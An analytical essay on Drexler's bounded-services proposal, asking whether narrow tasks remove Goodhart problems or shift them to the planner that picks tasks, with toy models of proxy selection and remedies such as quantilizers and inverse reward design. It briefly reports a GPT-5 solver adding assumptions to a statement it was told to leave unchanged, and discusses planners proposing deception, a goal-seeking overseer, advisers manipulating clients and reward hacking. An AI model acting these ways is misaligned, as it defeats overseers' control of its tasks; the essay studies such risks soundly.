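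Most of these papers predate AI systems that can write code, run experiments and prove theorems with little help. Older machine learning needed large datasets, which gave scientists a practical reason to choose problems that had them. Newer systems may loosen that constraint, or they may replace it with a preference for questions whose answers a computer can check.

A smaller range of topics isn't necessarily worse. Scientists might have left some areas because they were unpromising, and data-rich areas might be where discoveries are most likely. Published papers can't settle this, because they don't record the projects that scientists considered and dropped, or what those projects would have found. Researchers could learn more by asking scientists, before they start using AI, to list the questions open to them and rate each for importance and difficulty. They could then see which questions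 the scientists pursued, and whether the important but difficult ones were dropped first.

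## Whether narrow tasks remove Goodhart's problem or move it up a level

Drexler's proposal limits what each solver tries to achieve, but somebody still has to decide which tasks the solvers get. If a planner makes that choice by comparing scores, the problem with proxies may only have moved from the solver to the planner. This suspicion could mean any of three things:

- The planner brings back the same danger as an agent with an open-ended goal.
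- The planner brings back a danger of the same kind, but a smaller one.
- The planner creates a different danger, which is harder to notice.

### What a narrow task protects against

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a system is scored on some features of the world and ignores the others. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another. If the system raises its score to the maximum, it drives every ignored feature to its lowest possible level, because giving up a little more of an ignored feature always allows a little more of a scored one.

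In Neth's example, only happiness and beauty matter, and the true value is their sum. Resources allow any combination where 2^happiness + 2^beauty is at most 20, and neither can fall below zero. Suppose there are 3 units of each at the start, and a solver's task mentions only happiness.

| How far the solver gets | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
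| It uses the spare resources | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| It gives up some beauty | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| It gives up more | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| It reaches the highest possible score | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Here a weak solver does some good, but a strong one given the same task does harm. The result also depends on the starting point, since with 2 units of each at the start, even the strongest solver would leave things slightly better than before (4.25 instead of 4). Neth argues that harm is likely in practice because the world is usually somewhat balanced already, so completely losing an important feature would outweigh any gain elsewhere.

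The solver can do this damage only if it can trade away the ignored features. A model that predicts hospital bills outputs a number for each patient, and it can't improve its accuracy by making people sicker or taking nurses from another ward. Bounded services keep this advantage even when the task is badly chosen. The remaining harm comes from people acting on a good prediction of the wrong thing.

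### A better solver raises the stakes

A planner that looks for worthwhile tasks by predicted success is using it as a proxy for worth, and improving the solver doesn't improve that proxy. In the earlier hospital example, a much better solver might raise the chances of success from 0.2, 0.7 and 0.98 to 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99.

| Framing | Value if solved | Expected value, old solver | Expected value, new solver |
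|---|---|---|---|
| A: gain from the programme | 10 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| B: emergency visits | 4 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C: cost | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A planner that ranks by chance of success picks cost with both solvers, so it gains almost nothing from the new one. Compared with the best option, its choice gives up about 2.3 with the old solver and 8.5 with the new one. A planner that ranks by expected value would switch from B to A and achieve about three times as much as before.

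Designers can add a score for faithfulness, as in some of the systems described earlier, but that score is also a proxy. A planner that compares a hundred framings by estimated faithfulness will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high.

Drexler seems to accept that this work is still necessary. He suggests that AI advisers offer people options with different costs, benefits and risks, and let them choose. He adds that avoiding options that meet an objective in a perverse way depends on "the quality of the options and their assessment". So narrow tasks reduce what a solver can do wrong but don't remove the need to judge the tasks.

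### Is a planner a bounded service?

People discussing Drexler's report have disagreed about a simple case. Suppose one service spends an hour producing a plan, and another carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Both seem to qualify as bounded services because each has a limited job. But if someone asks the first for a plan to cure cancer, the one-hour limit doesn't prevent the plan from including theft, deception or worse.

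Defenders of the proposal reply that any long-term scheming would then be in the plan, not in the service that wrote it, and that people can read a plan before they act on it. Critics answer that a developer in a hurry could skip this step. Defenders also argue that "cure cancer" is too broad to count as a bounded task. This defence protects the proposal only by making its safety depend on which goals people give the software.

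Drexler divides cancer research into many jobs, such as developing techniques, running experiments, managing projects and allocating money, with regulators, doctors and patients overseeing parts of the work. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of this as one task for a single system to learn. But he expects AI to take on much of the management, which includes comparing research proposals. A system that compares proposals is a planner, and it could favour projects with easily measured results without breaking any law.

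*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) raises a more serious worry about the system that coordinates the others. This overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out complex plans over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use the services to pursue them. According to the post, Drexler would probably reply that the overseer could also be made of bounded services. The disagreement would then be about whether a system built this way could compete with an undivided one.

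Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that if developers split AI into separate services, either the services will lack the core of intelligence and won't matter much, or one of them will have enough general intelligence to bring back the whole problem of controlling it. He thinks Drexler's plan avoids the central problem instead of solving it.

Drexler replied that the proposal does not require limited intelligence. In his view, systems with limits on time and resources can still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and testing defences against attack. People could use them to prepare defences strong enough that a more dangerous system's plans would have little effect.

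Soares and Drexler disagree about whether a very capable planner must become a dangerous agent. The argument about easy framings doesn't settle this, because it doesn't assume a dangerous agent. A manufacturer can choose to predict cost without wanting power over anyone. The planner would pose the same danger as an open-ended agent only if it pursued long-term goals or if people carried out its harmful plans without checking them. Both are possible, but a preference for solvable tasks doesn't imply either.

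In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, an update to his report, Drexler writes that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models showed that one general system can provide many. General agents now look easier to build than he had thought, and he expects people to build them even though he sees little need for them. This weakens one practical reason for expecting the planner and the solver to be separate systems.

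### How much selection the planner applies

The best argument that the danger gets smaller is that there are fewer framings to choose from than solutions. Information theorists measure a choice in bits, each of which halves the number of options. Choosing one framing in 100 takes about 6.6 bits, while choosing the best of a million solutions takes about 20. A solver that builds its answer piece by piece can effectively search far more solutions than it could list.

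A short list protects well against rare flaws, such as the one-in-10,000 scoring bug mentioned earlier. A list of 100 framings has about a 1 per cent chance of containing an option with that bug, while a million solutions would contain about 100 such options.

Limiting the search offers less protection against gradual drift. In the earlier model, with a correlation of −0.4 between ease and faithfulness, the easiest of 100 framings is on average 1.00 standard deviation less faithful than the mean, and the easiest of a million is about 1.95 below it. Cutting the search from a million framings (20 bits) to 100 (6.6 bits) therefore removes only about half of the loss in faithfulness.

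The count also leaves out selection that happened before the final choice. If developers trained a planner on millions of tasks and rewarded it whenever the solver succeeded, it may have learned to write only easy framings. Choosing one of 100 framings would still count as 6.6 bits, but most of the selection would have happened during training. A planner that edits its framings in response to their scores also searches many more framings than the few it shows.

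Even a small amount of selection can cause a lot of harm, because a task's framing affects every answer the solver gives, while a mistake by the solver may affect only one. For example, the choice to predict healthcare costs affected every patient the algorithm scored.

If a planner needs a judge of faithfulness, somebody has to choose the judge, and that choice could go wrong in the same way, as could the choice of who chooses. But this regress does little harm if each level involves less searching or better judgment than the one below. Suppose a planner compares 100 framings, its designers compare 10 ways of scoring faithfulness, and a manager decides between two designers. Those choices involve about 6.6, 3.3 and 1 bits of selection, and there may be nothing left to select above the manager.

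Narrow tasks are not guaranteed to reduce the danger. If the designers try a hundred scores for faithfulness and keep the one that approves the most projects, they repeat the planner's mistake one level higher and probably make it worse. It is therefore reasonable to expect less danger from a planner with a short, fixed list and a careful judge, but doubtful for one that writes, tests and rewrites its own tasks.

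### Success at the wrong task

The best-supported claim is that a bad choice of task is hard to notice from the results. The hospital algorithm predicted costs well, and Aletheia's answers to unintended questions included 50 valid proofs. In both cases the work met its stated standard, so checking it against that standard again would have found nothing wrong.

A framing is in one way easier to inspect than a solution, because it is usually short. Anyone at the hospital can read "predict next year's cost" and object to it, but nobody can find the problem by reading the thousands of numbers inside a model. The danger is therefore easier to see in the written task than in the results, but only for a reader who knows the goal well. The experts who worked on Erdős 75 found that even a clear and non-trivial statement can be the wrong one.

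### What the remedies do in the model

If the danger has moved to the planner, changing how the planner chooses should reduce it. The same model of 100 framings gives a rough idea of how much. Solvability and faithfulness again have a correlation of −0.4. The planner estimates faithfulness with an error variance of 3, as in the earlier example of a careful planner, and the errors are unrelated to solvability.

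| How the planner chooses | Winner's solvability | Winner's faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the most solvable framing | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| Picks at random from the most solvable tenth | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Drops the half that look least faithful, then takes the most solvable | 2.1 | −0.4 |
| Keeps only the tenth that look most faithful, then takes the most solvable | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Takes the framing that looks most faithful | −0.5 | 1.3 |

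Even a rough estimate of faithfulness helps a lot in this model. Dropping half the list improves faithfulness more than picking at random from the top tenth does, and it reduces solvability less. The best rule depends on how much a faithful but unsolved task is worth, which for the hospital is very little.

### Choosing before anyone knows what is easy

The most direct remedy is to settle how a problem is framed before anyone estimates how solvable it is, so that predicted success can't influence the planner's choice. Adamczewski and Bloom came close to this when they chose Erdős problems for their difficulty and interest and then prevented the solver from changing the statements.

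The drawback is that some tasks will turn out to be hopeless. With the old solver in the hospital example, a planner that looked only at value would choose A, even though B had the higher expected value. An experienced planner may also guess which framings are easy without seeing a score. The solver can undo the choice later, as GPT-5 did when it added assumptions to a formal statement it was supposed to leave alone, so something has to stop the solver from changing the task.

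Drexler's discussion of advice suggests another version of this remedy. Suppose a plan would do 10 units of good, and the client has a 30 per cent chance of accepting it. An adviser rewarded for results expects a reward of 3, and could raise this to 9 by making acceptance 90 per cent likely, through honest persuasion or manipulation. If the reward depends only on how well the plan would work *once accepted*, the adviser expects 10 whatever the chance of acceptance, and so gains nothing from manipulating the client.

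Designers could treat solvability in the same way and reward a planner for how much good a framing would do once solved. The planner would then have no reason to prefer easy tasks or avoid impossible ones, and would choose a framing worth 10 even if its chance of success were one in a thousand. This approach suits advice better than planning, because a client who rejects a good plan can ask for another, whereas a solver may work for months on a hopeless task.

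### Setting a minimum and finding a separate judge

With a minimum standard for faithfulness, the planner first drops the framings that fall short and then picks the easiest of the rest, so predicted success still affects the choice but has less influence. A lenient minimum may not be enough. In the table, the winner was still less faithful than average after the planner dropped half the list. A strict minimum fixes this in the model, but in practice it may leave nothing to choose from. The planner will then have a reason to lower it, as some of the data scientists interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* did with their own standards.

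Better judgment makes a lenient minimum work. If the error variance falls from 3 to 1, the loss after dropping half the list almost disappears. Showing students a relevance score had a similar effect in the experiments described earlier.

The model assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to how solvable a task is. This is least plausible when the solver judges its own tasks. A system that finds a framing easy may also find reasons to think the framing is relevant, like the student who looked for a connection after seeing a high score. A separate judge who never sees the predicted success is less likely to do this.

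Drexler's update suggests using varied critics that compete to find flaws in proposals and have no memory of earlier rounds, which makes it harder for them to cooperate with the system they judge. It also points out that language models already provide broad models of what people approve of. These judges cost relatively little, but they can share blind spots, particularly if trained on similar data. Experts are often better informed but slow and expensive, as Feng and colleagues found with Aletheia's answers.

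### Solving several framings, or asking

A planner with enough money can have the problem solved under several framings and compare the results. The three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained, for example, ranked quite different groups of patients highest. The hospital can't tell from this difference which target is right, but it can see that the choice matters and which patients' treatment depends on it.

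*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) develops a related idea for robots. A designer writes a separate objective for each training environment instead of one that has to work in all of them. The robot treats each objective as evidence about a single true goal. The method assumes that, given the true goal, the designer writes each objective independently of the others.

That assumption could easily fail for a planner. If it prefers easy framings, all the framings it writes may leave out the same difficult part of the goal, and their agreement would mean little. Neth similarly argues that several proxies used at once can all miss a feature that nobody knows how to measure. Solving every framing also multiplies the work, so the planner may drop the hard ones first.

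Asking the person who set the goal often takes less work. When Ben Green explained which kind of function he had meant, he settled a question that no proof could have answered. Drexler expects planning systems to question their users, explain the options and report possible side effects, and argues that this is part of good design.

People can't always answer, though. They may not have thought about the difference between two framings, or they may have died decades ago, like Erdős. They may also prefer whichever option the planner presents best. Drexler warns that if AI developers compete for customers, the most popular advice may be the most appealing rather than the most useful. If clients like a planner because its projects always succeed, their approval would reward it for continuing to propose easy ones.

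### Treating the task as evidence

A solver can also be cautious about the task it receives. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes that a robot treat its stated objective as evidence about the true goal. The robot starts with a set of possible goals and updates the probability of each based on how likely its designer would have been to write this objective if that goal were the true one. It then avoids situations where the goals that remain plausible would rate the outcome very differently. The key assumption, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, is that designers tend to choose objectives that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind.

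Suppose that, before receiving the task "predict cost", a solver assigns equal probability to the hospital wanting to find expensive patients and wanting to find ill ones. The analysts developed the task with patients who could easily get care, so the expensive patients were mostly the ill ones. They might have written "predict cost" 90 per cent of the time if the goal were to find expensive patients and 60 per cent of the time if it were to find ill ones. Given the task, the probability that the goal is to find ill patients is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9), or 40 per cent. A solver that took the task literally would set this probability at zero.

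This solver would follow the stated task for most patients, but it would be uncertain about a patient with five illnesses and low bills, because the two goals conflict there. It could pass that case to a nurse. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original experiments reduced "reward hacking", in which a system exploits flaws in its objective, and describes an extension that asks the user about situations where the system is very uncertain.

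The method takes computing time, and a solver that avoids everything unfamiliar may not get much done, nor can it infer a goal that isn't on its list. A planner that chooses tasks by predicted success also breaks the method's key assumption. If the planner would have written "predict cost" whichever patients the hospital wanted, because cost is easy to predict, the wording is not evidence about the goal. The solver would then be too confident that it should look for expensive patients. It would do better to start from the hospital's original request than from the planner's task.

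### Choosing at random from the better options

Another approach is the *quantilizer*, proposed by Jessica Taylor of MIRI, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of taking the single best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the idea with an AI system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. The most profitable strategy might cause one, while an ordinary good strategy probably wouldn't.

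A quantilizer that draws at random from the top tenth of options is at most ten times as likely to pick any given option as a random draw from the whole list. If one framing in a hundred is disastrous, a random draw picks it 1 per cent of the time and the quantilizer at most 10 per cent. A planner that always picks the top-scoring option might pick it every time. *When to use quantilization* describes Taylor's proof that no other rule gets a higher average score within the same limit.

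In the model of 100 framings, drawing from the top half instead of the top tenth reduces the average loss of faithfulness from about 0.70 to about 0.32 standard deviations, but it also lowers average solvability from 1.7 to 0.8. When easy framings tend to be less faithful, no version of this rule beats a completely random choice on faithfulness. The rule protects better against rare disasters than against a consistent bias towards easy tasks.

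The guarantee also depends on the original list, so it doesn't help if most of the framings are bad. It weakens when a planner makes many choices in a row. If the planner draws three times, each from a top tenth, a harmful combination could be up to a thousand times as likely as it would be if it chose at random from the full lists. A planner that divides a large project into hundreds of tasks would need to apply the limit to the whole plan, which is much harder to calculate.

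Nobody can say in advance how large the fraction should be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the point where optimisation turns harmful depends on how the proxy differs from the true goal, which nobody can write down exactly. It therefore recommends a fixed limit on optimisation, with a safety margin.

Neth considers a more flexible rule of optimising until things get worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This doesn't require measuring the true goal exactly, but somebody has to notice the decline and work out what caused it. A hospital might not learn for years that the patients its model missed were getting sicker at home, and it would then have to separate the model's effect from everything else that had changed.
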